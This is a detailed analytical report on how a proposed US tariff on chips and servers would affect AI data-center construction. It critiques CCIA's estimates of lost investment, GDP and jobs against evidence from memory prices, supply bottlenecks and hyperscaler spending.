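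These duties mostly don't apply to computers. CSIS found that the April rules exclude GPU boards and server racks, and that the list of taxed products omits large backup generators and switchgear. Developers pay the duties mainly on structural steel and cooling units, and to a lesser extent on pump parts, electrical conductors and transformer components. They can also pay indirectly, because cooling systems made in the United States typically have 30% to 60% imported content.

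The Bank of Italy cost breakdown gives a rough upper limit for power and cooling. Electrical systems make up 12% of the cost of an AI data center and cooling 8%, together $2 billion of a $10 billion project. If all of that were imported equipment subject to a 25% duty, the tariff would add $500 million, about a third of Wagener's $1.56 billion. The real amount must be far smaller, because part of the $2 billion pays for labor, American products and equipment the tariff doesn't cover.

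In August 2025, CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* estimated that tariffs then in place or proposed, not only those on metals, would add $75 billion to $100 billion in costs over five years. That is $15 billion to $20 billion a year, less than a third of what CCIA expects from a 25% tariff on chips and servers. The CSIS estimate predates the April 2026 changes.

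## How was the estimate of cancelled and delayed data centers made?

CCIA estimated in June 2026 that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of the data-center construction planned in the United States from 2026 to 2030. To make the estimate, Trevor Wagener divided the $2.25 trillion of planned spending among three groups of builders and assumed how much of its spending each group would cancel, delay or move abroad if its costs rose by 15.6%.

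| Builders | Planned spending | Assumed loss | Lost spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $1.35 trillion (60%) | 10% | $135 billion |
| Merchant developers and AI-native operators | $675 billion (30%) | 40% | $270 billion |
| Others | $225 billion (10%) | 20% | $45 billion |
| Total | $2.25 trillion | 20% | $450 billion |

AI-native operators, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, rent out computing power for AI. The last group includes companies that build for their own use, landlords that rent space to many tenants, and projects that could easily go to another country.

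Wagener then treated each lost dollar of construction as a lost dollar of gross domestic product (GDP). A loss of $450 billion over five years is $90 billion a year, or 0.29% of a $31.4 trillion economy. He converted that into jobs using Okun's law, a rule of thumb that unemployment rises by about half a percentage point when output falls 1% below its potential. Half of 0.29% is a little over 0.14%, or about 243,000 people in a labor force of 170 million. This is the number out of work at any one time while the loss lasts, so it does not grow by 243,000 every year.

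### The three loss rates

Wagener assumed the 10%, 40% and 20% rates. He explained why each group might cut back, but did not derive the rates from a survey, a statistical model or a record of past projects.

The estimate depends more on the loss rates than on the 80% import share. If merchant developers gave up 20% of their plans instead of 40%, the total would fall from $450 billion to $315 billion, and at 60% it would rise to $585 billion. Changing the import share within Wagener's range moves the effective tax by only about two percentage points either way, and he gave no formula that links the tax to the loss rates. The Next Web, which called the study "an advocacy document with a methodology attached", thought the estimate depended mostly on the import share.

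His 10% for hyperscalers is believable. They build within budgets that their boards approve, and CCIA expected them to postpone later phases or move some sites, but rarely to abandon a building already under way. If costs rose 15.6% and a company kept its budget fixed, it would build 13.5% less, so a 10% loss means that boards would raise budgets by about 4%. They might raise them further, since CSIS wrote in August 2025 that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft might absorb higher costs in the short term to keep their AI plans on schedule. The total loss would fall to $315 billion if hyperscalers absorbed the whole increase, and would be about $497 billion if they kept their budgets fixed.

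Merchant developers account for $270 billion of the $450 billion, and their investors' returns depend on borrowing. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a data center that earns $100 million a year after running costs, a yield of 10%. The developer borrows $700 million at 7% and raises the other $300 million from investors. After $49 million in interest, the investors keep $51 million a year, a return of 17%.

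If the tariff raises the cost to $1.156 billion and the income stays the same, the developer borrows $809 million, pays $56.6 million in interest and has $43.4 million left for investors who have put in $347 million. Their return falls to 12.5%. If the lenders refused to cover any of the extra cost, the return would fall to 11.2%.

The inputs are invented, but the assumed level of borrowing is realistic. Sacra reports that a data-center project in Abilene, Texas, used $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, so debt made up about 66% of its financing.

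According to CCIA, investors in merchant projects commonly expect 11% to 19%, and a 15.6% rise in cost would use up roughly the whole cushion in a typical deal. In the example the return drops by 4.5 points and stays within that range. On the same loan terms, a project that started at 19% would still return 14.2%. One that started at 11% would return 7.3%, barely more than the lenders earn for taking much less risk. (These are simple yearly returns, while developers usually calculate an internal rate of return, which also takes account of when the money arrives.)

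A tariff of this size would therefore probably stop the weakest merchant projects. To say that it would stop 40% of all merchant projects, Wagener would need to know how many are near the bottom of the range and what return their investors require, but he gives neither figure.

The example also keeps the developer's income fixed, which may be too pessimistic for new leases. A developer that raised its yearly income by half of the 15.6% would earn its investors about 14.8%. Developers are in a good position to ask for higher rents, since vacancy in the main US markets was 1.4% in mid-2026 despite record supply, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited by Facilities Dive. A developer that has already signed a long lease, such as the 15-year lease at Abilene, has less room to raise its rent.

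Some developers would not pay a server tariff. At Abilene, Crusoe constructs the buildings and its tenant, Oracle, installs the servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*. The tariff would hurt Crusoe only if tenants responded by renting less space. CoreWeave and Lambda buy their own chips and would pay the higher price directly. CCIA put all of these companies in one group and applied the same loss rate to them.

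Wagener's only real example of a lost merchant project also comes from Abilene. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI gave up a 600-megawatt expansion there that was part of OpenAI's data-center program, Stargate. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributed the decision to drawn-out financing talks and OpenAI's changing needs. CCIA cited the case as proof that financial strain can lead to cancellation.

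But Meta considered leasing the space, and Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure it, Tom's Hardware reported. Microsoft then agreed to lease about 700 megawatts that Oracle and OpenAI had left behind, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. On 27 March, three weeks after Bloomberg's report, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next to its existing one, which is probably the same project. The United States seems to have lost no capacity, and all of this happened before CCIA published its estimate in June.

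A paused project in Wyoming is better evidence that merchant projects are fragile. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data*, reported that Crusoe had stopped work on a planned data center there after failing to win customers, including Google. But a tariff would make it harder to find tenants only by making them more cautious.

Although Wagener assumed the individual rates, his 20% total is close to what published research on technology purchases would suggest. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) uses a price elasticity of 1.15 for information and communications technology (ICT), meaning that purchases fall 1.15% for each 1% rise in price. It also cites a study by Cette and colleagues that found 1.3. With a 15.6% price rise, those elasticities give an 18% to 20% fall in purchases. This is only weak support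 for Wagener's total, because the elasticities describe ICT in general, including products that households buy. A company that thinks it must have more computing power than its rivals may care much less about price.

### Delays and moves abroad

CCIA counted a project as lost if its developer cancelled it, moved it abroad or delayed it beyond 2030. A data center that opens in 2031 still gives work to American builders, but the June estimate counts all of its delayed spending as lost. Wagener did not divide the 20% among the three outcomes. He mentioned cancellation only for merchant developers and AI-native operators, so at most $270 billion of the $450 billion would come from cancelled projects.

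Many projects are already late for other reasons. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that supports tariffs, says that about 40% of planned US capacity faces delays linked to shortages of power equipment, and that large transformers can take up to five years to arrive. CCIA itself cited a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centers planned for 2026 were facing delays.

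Wagener took those delays as a sign that the buildout could not easily withstand another shock. The delays also make it harder to attribute a late project to a tariff. If a site cannot get power until 2031, its developer will miss the 2030 cutoff with or without a tariff on servers.

The period used in the June estimate is also slightly too long. It starts in January 2026, but the exemption still covered data centers when CCIA published it. Leaving out 2026 reduces planned spending to $1.8 trillion and the loss to $360 billion. The yearly loss stays at $90 billion because the period is also shorter.

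Wagener thought that higher US costs would make Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf more attractive, since hyperscalers already have campuses there. Building abroad may also become more expensive, because in November 2026 Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centers in other countries, according to Mint's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US firms building data centres abroad*. He gave no rate or date. Such a tax would keep some projects in the United States, but a developer that could not afford to build in either place would have to cancel.

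### From lost construction to lost GDP

A dollar spent on a data center adds less than a dollar directly to US GDP, because GDP leaves out imports. CCIA estimated that 65 cents of each dollar was value produced in the US. Wagener multiplied this by 1.7 to include the business construction brings to suppliers and the money workers spend, which gave about $1.10. He rounded that down to $1 and called the result slightly conservative.

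The 65 cents looks high compared with his other assumptions. By his figures for computing equipment, about 62 cents of each dollar goes to imports, leaving 38 cents. He got from 38 to 65 cents by adding back the margins that American companies earn from designing chips made abroad. He cited Nvidia's gross margin and industry research that US companies capture roughly half the value in the world's chip industry.

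Those margins are American income, so it makes sense to include them when measuring what the buildout is worth to the United States, but including them in the loss is harder to justify. Nvidia loses its margin only if it sells fewer chips or lowers its price, and in a shortage another buyer would probably soon take a chip that a developer in Texas turned down. In October the research firm TrendForce expected worldwide AI server shipments to grow by nearly 36% in 2027, according to UDN's *集邦：明年CSP資本支出突破1.5兆美元 AI伺服器產值增逾九成*. TrendForce listed Tesla, CoreWeave and government-backed AI projects among the buyers, and said that some suppliers were asking customers to pay in advance.

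Nvidia also keeps its margin when a company moves a project abroad. If Microsoft built in Canada instead of Ohio, it would still buy Nvidia's chips, whether or not chips were scarce. Relocation is one of the three outcomes that CCIA counted.

Without the design margins, each lost dollar reduces GDP by 64 cents (38 cents multiplied by 1.7). The annual loss falls from $90 billion to about $58 billion, or 0.18% of GDP, and the number of jobs falls to about 156,000. The right figure could be higher if the shortage ends, because chip designers would find it much harder to replace a lost American order. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects an oversupply of computing capacity by 2027 or 2028, according to The Decoder.

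The multiplier may also be too high. Wagener chose 1.7 because it is near the low end of the Commerce Department's figures for nonresidential construction. But multipliers of this kind don't account for the other work that people and suppliers would find if a project were cancelled. For example, some electricians who lost a data-center contract would wire something else. Wagener also applied the multiplier to a chip designer's profits, though a construction multiplier has little to do with them.

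Capital Economics expects a smaller effect on the economy. It estimated that a 10% annual drop in AI spending from current levels would take about 0.1% off GDP growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. If "current levels" means the roughly $800 billion that the firm expects hyperscalers to spend in 2026, an $80 billion drop would reduce GDP by about $31 billion, or about 40 cents per dollar of lost spending. At that rate, CCIA's $90 billion of lost construction would reduce GDP by about $35 billion a year. This comparison is rough because hyperscalers also spend outside the United States and the 0.1% is rounded.

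The same article describes a loss that CCIA left out. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics said the greatest drag from an AI slowdown could come from consumers. Wealthier Americans have been spending more because their AI shares have risen, and they might cut back if those shares fell.

CCIA also did not offset its estimate with the revenue from the tariff. If construction fell by 20%, about $281 billion of the $351 billion in duty would remain, or $56 billion a year. Companies would pay that money to the government, so it is neither a gain nor a loss to the country as a whole. But the government could spend it or cut other taxes, and either would support some jobs that the 243,000 figure leaves out.

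ITIF did count both sides in a 2025 estimate of a 25% chip tariff. It concluded that slower growth would cost the government more in lost taxes than the tariff brought in, for a net loss of $165 billion in the tenth year. That result depends on ITIF's forecast of long-term growth, which in its 2026 version comes from the following steps:

- A 25% tariff raises ICT prices by 22.6%, after allowing for duties already in place.
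- Purchases fall by 26%, which ITIF applies to $48.1 billion of chip imports to get $12.5 billion.
- That is 3.2% of an ICT capital stock of $396 billion.
- GDP falls by 0.06% for each 1% of ICT capital lost, so growth is 0.19% lower in the first year.

By the tenth year the reduction reaches 0.60%. Unlike CCIA, ITIF includes the output that businesses lose because they own fewer productive machines. Its first step is doubtful because chips are only part of the price of most ICT products, so a 25% tariff on chips would not raise the price of a whole laptop by 22.6%. The second step errs in the other direction because the $48.1 billion leaves out chips that enter the country inside finished goods, as most do. ITIF's 0.19% and CCIA's 0.29% are similar, but the two organisations measured different things, so neither result confirms the other.

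### Milder versions of the tariff

CCIA also estimated the damage from three less severe tariff designs. The last column below shows what the yearly loss would be if it shrank in proportion to the effective tax.

| Design | Effective tax | Yearly GDP loss | Jobs at risk | Loss in proportion to tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | $90 billion | 243,000 | $90 billion |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | $45 billion | 122,000 | $36 billion |
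| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 98,000 | $27 billion |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 43,000 | $11 billion |

In Wagener's estimate, cutting the rate to 10% removes 60% of the tax but only half of the damage. This does not fit well with his description of merchant projects going over a "cliff" when their returns get too low. If there were a cliff, a small tax should leave most projects short of it and do proportionally less harm than a large one. In the invented example, a 6.2% rise in cost lowers the investors' return from 17% to about 15%, which few of them would reject. Wagener did not publish a full set of loss rates for these cases.

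Wagener based the 4.7% on the CSIS estimate that exempting loose chips would reduce the burden by only about 20%. He inferred from this that exempting servers would reduce it by roughly 70%. But the CSIS estimate covers all chip imports, including chips inside phones and cars. Under Wagener's spending shares, exempting servers would leave only networking and storage equipment to tax. The rate would then be about 3.4%, plus whatever companies paid on chips they imported to assemble servers in the United States.

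None of the three designs includes the investment-linked relief that Lutnick favored, so Wagener has no estimate for the version the administration was discussing most seriously. He published in June, before Politico described that version.

### The October update

In October, CCIA doubled its estimate of the investment at risk to about $900 billion, this time for 2027 to 2031. The yearly cost rose to $180 billion, or 0.56% of GDP, and the number of jobs to 474,000.

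The update kept the effective tax at 15.6%. Wagener described it as the June model with a larger spending forecast, a later period and newer figures for GDP and the labor force. If he also kept the 20% loss, the $900 billion estimate implies planned spending of $4.5 trillion, exactly twice the June base. The dollar increase would then come entirely from the larger base, which also reflects the move to later years. The jobs estimate slightly less than doubled because the economy had also grown.

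It was reasonable to raise the forecast of annual US spending from $450 billion in the June estimate to $900 billion in CCIA's October estimate. The June figure was well below the $800 billion that Capital Economics expects hyperscalers to spend in 2026, even allowing for what they spend abroad. During 2026, Goldman Sachs raised its own forecast of capital spending for 2025 to 2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*. TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage* cites a Brookings estimate of $10.3 trillion for US data centers and related AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, which is almost $1.3 trillion a year.

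The estimate of spending at risk doubled, but the number of data centers at risk may have grown less because prices are rising. TrendForce raised its 2027 spending forecast for nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to more than $1.5 trillion, and UDN reports that the main reasons were more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments. TrendForce expects the value of AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 and shipments to grow by nearly 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. If CCIA's new forecast reflects the same price increases, part of the additional $450 billion would pay for higher prices rather than more machines. Much of that money would go to foreign suppliers, which makes it even less likely that each lost dollar of spending would reduce US GDP by a dollar.

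## Do higher equipment prices slow data-center construction?

Memory chips became so expensive in 2026 that data-center builders had to pay far more for the same servers, without any new tariff. Their response is better evidence of how higher prices affect construction than the loss rates CCIA assumed.

Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in a server, rose about 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce expected a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Together, those increases would more than triple prices in six months.

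### What the hyperscalers did

In April, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that higher prices for memory and other components accounted for $25 billion of the $190 billion the company planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The same plan would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so the increase added about 15%, almost the same as the 15.6% that Wagener expected from a 25% tariff. Microsoft did not cut its plan to offset the increase. Even without the extra $25 billion, its budget exceeded analysts' average forecast of $152 billion.

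Amazon raised its budget in July from $200 billion to $220 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the higher cost of memory, according to an article from The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. Meta added $10 billion to the top of its budget range in April, citing component prices along with land, power and skilled labor. Google also raised its budget in July, but said it did so because new capacity was arriving faster than planned.

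These were the four companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital expenditure (capex), in billions of dollars. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled most of them in *Follow the CAPEX*, and the April column comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Company | Start of 2026 | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
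| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |

Microsoft cut its capex forecast twice for reasons other than prices. The July cut came from an accounting change, Microsoft (2026) explained on its earnings call. The company began to assume that its data centers would last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases became operating leases, which capex excludes. In October, Microsoft cut another $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity it had agreed to rent, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*.

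The four companies' actual spending also rose, to more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Google both expect a significant increase in 2027.

### Absorbing the cost or buying fewer machines

One explanation is that buyers paid the higher prices because demand was so strong. Jassy said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet Amazon's demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. A cloud company short of capacity loses rent on every server it fails to install, so it will pay more for servers as long as the rent covers the cost. Hood said Microsoft could also reflect higher component prices in new contracts, so its customers would bear part of the increase.

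The other explanation is that budgets grew for reasons of their own, while each dollar bought fewer machines.

There is some evidence that higher equipment prices slow data-center construction. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter and that 26.8% of it went to Nvidia, down from a peak of 33.2% three quarters earlier. Spending on memory may have displaced some spending on GPUs. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also using more chips they design themselves, which would lower Nvidia's share even if prices had not changed. Nvidia's sales to the five companies still grew quickly, reaching $48.7 billion in the June quarter. A year earlier the companies spent about $97 billion in total, so even at its peak share Nvidia would have received no more than about $32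 billion.

Physical measures of construction are more useful here than dollars. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity in the June quarter and remained on track to roughly double its total in two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites through satellite images and local filings, barely changed its forecasts while memory prices were soaring. In six months, its estimate of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Its estimate for colocation, where a landlord builds and tenants rent, changed by less than 5%.

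Hyperscalers seem to have absorbed most of the price increase, at least for sites opening in 2026. But companies committed to those sites before the worst of the increase, so any cuts would show up first in projects due in 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis also measures buildings and power, so its data may not show whether a data center that opened on time has empty racks.

A more basic problem with using memory prices to predict the effect of a tariff is that memory became expensive largely because hyperscalers wanted so much of it. High prices and high spending had the same cause, so seeing them together does not show that buyers are indifferent to price. A tariff would raise prices whether or not demand was growing.

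Memory prices also rose in every country at once, so unlike a US tariff, the increase gave companies no reason to build data centers outside the United States.

Both differences make a tariff more harmful than a memory shortage of the same size. Even so, Microsoft's 15% is evidence against the idea that such a cost increase stops hyperscalers from building. Wagener's 10% loss for hyperscalers looks more like an upper estimate than a middle one if demand stays as strong as it was in 2026.

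### A dearer server or a more powerful one?

CCIA cites a 9% fall in the number of data-processing units imported from Mexico between 2019 and 2025, alongside a steep rise in their average value. The decline in units continued in 2026. In the first eight months of the year, the number fell 24% from a year earlier, while the value more than doubled. If that is the total value, the average unit was worth more than 2.6 times as much as a year earlier.

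A jump of that size in one year is too large to be an ordinary price rise. Customs officers count machines, and the machines being imported have changed. The Pegatron rack holds 18 compute trays but counts as one machine when it enters the United States. If an importer replaced 18 separate servers with one such rack, the official count would fall by 17 even though computing power had risen.

The figures therefore cannot show that high prices led companies to buy less computing power, and Wagener does not use them for that. But when he writes that servers are becoming more expensive, he combines two changes that have opposite effects on a builder. A company that pays three times as much for ten times the computing power gets more for each dollar, while one that pays three times as much for the same memory gets less.

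Separating them would require the price of a fixed amount of computing. Microsoft, for example, says its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest hardware elsewhere in its fleet. If Microsoft had to pay a 25% duty on the full cost of the Maia hardware, that gain would shrink to 4% (1.30 divided by 1.25). The company would lose most of the benefit of a new generation of chips, but computing would still be slightly cheaper than before, which helps explain how builders can keep expanding while prices rise.

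### What else holds up construction

The Bloomberg report that CCIA cited on delayed data centers, *America's AI Build-Out Hinges on Chinese Electrical Parts* (1 April 2026), relied on data from the market intelligence firm Sightline Climate. According to TechSpot (2026), Sightline estimated that developers would delay or cancel 30% to 50% of the AI data centers planned for the year, mainly because they could not get electrical equipment or enough power.

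Transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level a site can use, are among the worst bottlenecks. The wait for a large one was 24 to 30 months before 2020 and is now up to five years, while AI companies like to finish a data center in under 18 months, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*.

The headline figure is weak, however, because sources disagree on how much capacity was planned. TechSpot reported that developers planned at least 16 gigawatts for 2026 and had only about 5 under construction, while Knuhtsen and colleagues put the planned US total at about 12. TechSpot's larger total may be global. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described a February Sightline report that found no sign of construction for up to 11 gigawatts of global capacity, which matches the gap between TechSpot's two figures.

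Knuhtsen and colleagues also dispute the 5-gigawatt figure. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than that under construction for their own use. In their view, Sightline mostly counted large public announcements, many from inexperienced developers that had no financing, grid agreement or equipment on order. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due in 2026, and satellite images show no work at the site.

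SemiAnalysis's main point is convincing because data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios, so a project with no construction in February was very unlikely to open that year. Calling such a project "delayed" gives too much credence to the developer's original date. However, SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, which gives it a commercial reason to attack other people's numbers, and outsiders cannot check its satellite counts.

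Knuhtsen and colleagues do not deny that real projects run late. Their examples have little to do with the price of chips:

- In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to finish a 50-megawatt building for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took 10 or 11, by SemiAnalysis' estimate, because suppliers were late and the installation of power and cooling equipment took longer than expected.
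- In New Mexico, a large campus for Oracle needs a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let it cross public land, federal regulators opened a full review, and SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power to 2029.
- In Denton, Texas, permits, design changes, weather and construction problems held up a site that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave.

Grid connections take 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Some developers have turned to on-site gas generators or fuel cells, but Latitude Media reported that only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 would rely solely on their own power.

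Local opposition is also growing, though the projects it has blocked so far were mostly at an early stage. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data centers. Maine's proposal advanced furthest, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had less than 5 megawatts of data-center capacity planned.

Additions to the pipeline were already slowing before most of these price increases. Developers added 25 gigawatts of new projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to data from the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie reported by Munis (2026). That is still about twice the US capacity that Sightline expected for all of 2026.

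Chips are scarce too. Hood said in April that Microsoft would be short of GPUs, CPUs and storage through at least the end of the year. TrendForce's *Trump Reportedly Eyes Broad Chip Tariffs on End Products* (2026) cited a Korean newspaper's report that significant new memory supply would not arrive until 2028.

### Why a tariff would delay some projects and not others

A data center can't open until everything it needs is ready. Suppose a building takes 18 months and its grid connection takes 30. If a tariff adds six months to the developer's search for lenders before construction starts, the building is finished after 24 months and still has to wait for power. The tariff raises the project's cost but does not delay its opening. At a site that already has power, the same six months would push the opening from month 18 to month 24.

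The same reasoning applies to the country as a whole. Suppose manufacturers can supply transformers for 60 data centers a year and developers want to build 100. If a tariff leads developers to drop 20 of those projects, the other 80 still compete for 60 sets of transformers, and the country still gets 60 data centers. Construction falls only if developers drop more than 40. Real shortages are less simple, since equipment for one site may not suit another, but Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which several manufacturers have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead and the next buyer in the queue replaces any that cancels.

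This is a serious objection to CCIA's estimate of lost construction. If other shortages already prevent developers from building everything they have planned, some of the projects in that estimate would not have been finished by 2030 even without a tariff, and canceling others would free up equipment for someone else to use. The shortage that CCIA cited in October as a reason against a tariff also limits how much construction a tariff can prevent.

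The objection gets weaker towards the end of the decade. Hitachi Energy expects to open a new transformer plant in Virginia in 2028, around the time memory supply should also increase. As equipment becomes easier to get, more projects will depend on whether their owners can pay for them, so a tariff still in force then could slow construction more than one in 2027.

### Who runs short of money first

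Hyperscalers have less spare cash than they did in June, when CCIA said they were paying for data centers from their own cash flow. Fitzgerald calculated that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion over those 12 months. Google and Meta spent more than they took in during the third quarter, although a European fine and a buildup of chip inventory added to Google's shortfall.

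A 25% tariff would cost the industry about $70 billion a year at 2026 import levels. If hyperscalers paid 60% of that, their share of construction in CCIA's estimate, they would owe $42 billion, or two-thirds of the four companies' remaining free cash flow. They could afford it, since Meta alone held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. But they would have to borrow more or sell more shares at a time when investors have become less patient. According to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 12% of its market value, its worst day ever, the day after it reported its cash shortfall and a fall in profit.

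Several of Microsoft's rivals have already issued shares or taken on new debt to pay for data centers, according to UDN's *微軟財報／Azure雲端強勁成長48% 自由現金流高於預估…盤後股價漲* (2026). Meta is also using outside money, though less visibly. It has agreed to invest only 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will then rent the buildings.

If hyperscalers did decide to save money, they would probably cut servers first. Hood said in July that about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, which it can order relatively late. By October the share was about 75%. She said that if demand weakened, Microsoft would slow those purchases and could also construct buildings more slowly. A server tariff would therefore fall on the part of the budget that is easiest to postpone.

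On the other hand, these companies have signed large contracts. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. A company cannot easily cancel such orders because of a new duty, so in the first year or two a tariff would probably reduce its cash more than its construction.

Merchant developers have less room to absorb higher prices. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, already volatile for weeks, fell about 5% in late October after Microsoft disclosed the late deliveries. Interest rates were rising, and investors feared that borrowing would become too expensive or that lenders would start to pull back, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

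A tariff and higher interest rates together would reduce investors' returns much more than either alone. In the invented example of a $1 billion data center with 70% debt, the tariff lowered the return from 17% to 12.5%. Raising the interest rate from 7% to 8% would lower the return to 14.7% without a tariff and to 10.2% with one, which is below CCIA's range for merchant projects. A developer that could survive a tariff when interest rates are low might therefore not survive one in 2027.

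In *Tariff Armageddon?*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) made a similar argument about the April 2025 tariffs. They thought those tariffs would hurt AI builders mainly by making capital harder to get, because most GPU servers were exempt and the total cost of owning and running them would rise by less than 2%. A tariff on servers would create the same financial pressure and also add a large direct cost.

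Shortages of electrical equipment make a lack of cash more of a problem. Manufacturers increasingly ask for a deposit to hold a place in the queue, and Knuhtsen and colleagues heard that 10% to 15% was now normal for on-site power systems. A developer that must set aside cash for a server tariff has less for turbine deposits and may lose its place to a hyperscaler.

Nationally, that could shift projects to other companies more than it reduces construction. At Abilene, for example, Microsoft agreed to lease what Oracle and OpenAI had given up. But hyperscalers also rely on merchant developers. The $5 billion that Microsoft cut from its 2026 forecast was for computing capacity it had arranged to rent from them and could not quickly replace.

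## How do the administration and other tariff supporters answer?

Supporters of a broad chip tariff argue that the United States relies on foreign factories for chips it can't do without, and that companies will keep buying abroad until imports cost more. They have said little about how much the tariff would add to the price of a server.

### The security case

Trump based the January tariff on Lutnick's finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Lutnick considered this too little for projected defense needs, since radar, missile guidance and drones depend on advanced chips. He also found that chips are essential to all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure, in uses such as reactor safety systems and pacemakers. He warned that an interruption in imports could strain industry and the armed forces, according to the Federal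 Register text.

The US share of global wafer fabrication fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a fact sheet on the trade deal with Taiwan. The department blames the decline on foreign industrial policies that distort trade. If it is right, a tariff would partly correct that distortion.

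The security case applies to data centers too. A data center can still open if it costs 15.6% more, but not if it can't get chips. Because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, a Chinese blockade of the island would cut off most new AI servers. Existing data centers would also suffer once their servers needed replacing.

Individual companies have little reason to protect the country against this. If Microsoft paid extra for American chips while its rivals kept buying from Taiwan, it alone would bear the cost, while everyone would benefit from the additional American factories. A tariff spreads the cost across all the companies that buy chips.

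Lutnick's findings support a tariff on chips in general better than one on data-center servers. He found that imported AI chips threaten national security when they do not help build up the US technology supply chain. Trump exempted data centers on the same reasoning, writing that imported chips could speed up American AI innovation. Ending the exemption would reverse that judgment after less than a year.

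Some of Trump's supporters also doubt that a broad tariff would make the country safer. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump needs a smarter play on chip tariffs*, Bucci (2026) praises the president's trade policy but warns that broad chip tariffs could raise defense costs and create supply bottlenecks. The effect on defense costs would depend partly on whether Trump kept the January exemption for the US public sector.

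### What officials said in August and September

The White House's published replies to Politico's article did not address the cost of data centers. Mint reported that Desai, the spokesperson who called reshoring chip manufacturing a "top priority", also said the administration's policies had already secured hundreds of billions of dollars in semiconductor investment. According to The Business Times, the official who told Reuters that reports of unannounced tariffs were "baseless speculation" also credited the administration with trillions of dollars of voluntary investment in key sectors.

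The investment is real, but it is hard to say how much came from tariff policy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its Arizona project in 2020 at $12 billion and has since raised its planned spending to $265 billion. CSIS credits the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 subsidy law, with encouraging more than half a trillion dollars of private investment across the industry. When TSMC added its latest $100 billion in July 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked American customers and all levels of government but attributed the increase to strong demand, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

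The threat of a tariff may still have helped, even while importers were paying almost nothing. If so, the administration has a reason to keep making the threat, but the industry can also argue that the duty itself is unnecessary.

On 2 September, six days after the "baseless speculation" remark, Lutnick confirmed on CNBC that a "targeted" chip tariff was coming and that companies building in the United States would not pay it. Politico had reported that he wanted to tie foreign companies' relief to investment in US chip manufacturing, which he called "exactly right", according to The Korea Times. He said companies knew the tariffs were coming but gave no details of the rate or scope, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Working On Semiconductor Tariff Framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says*. Data-center companies therefore learned that a tariff was likely, but not whether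 it would apply to their servers.

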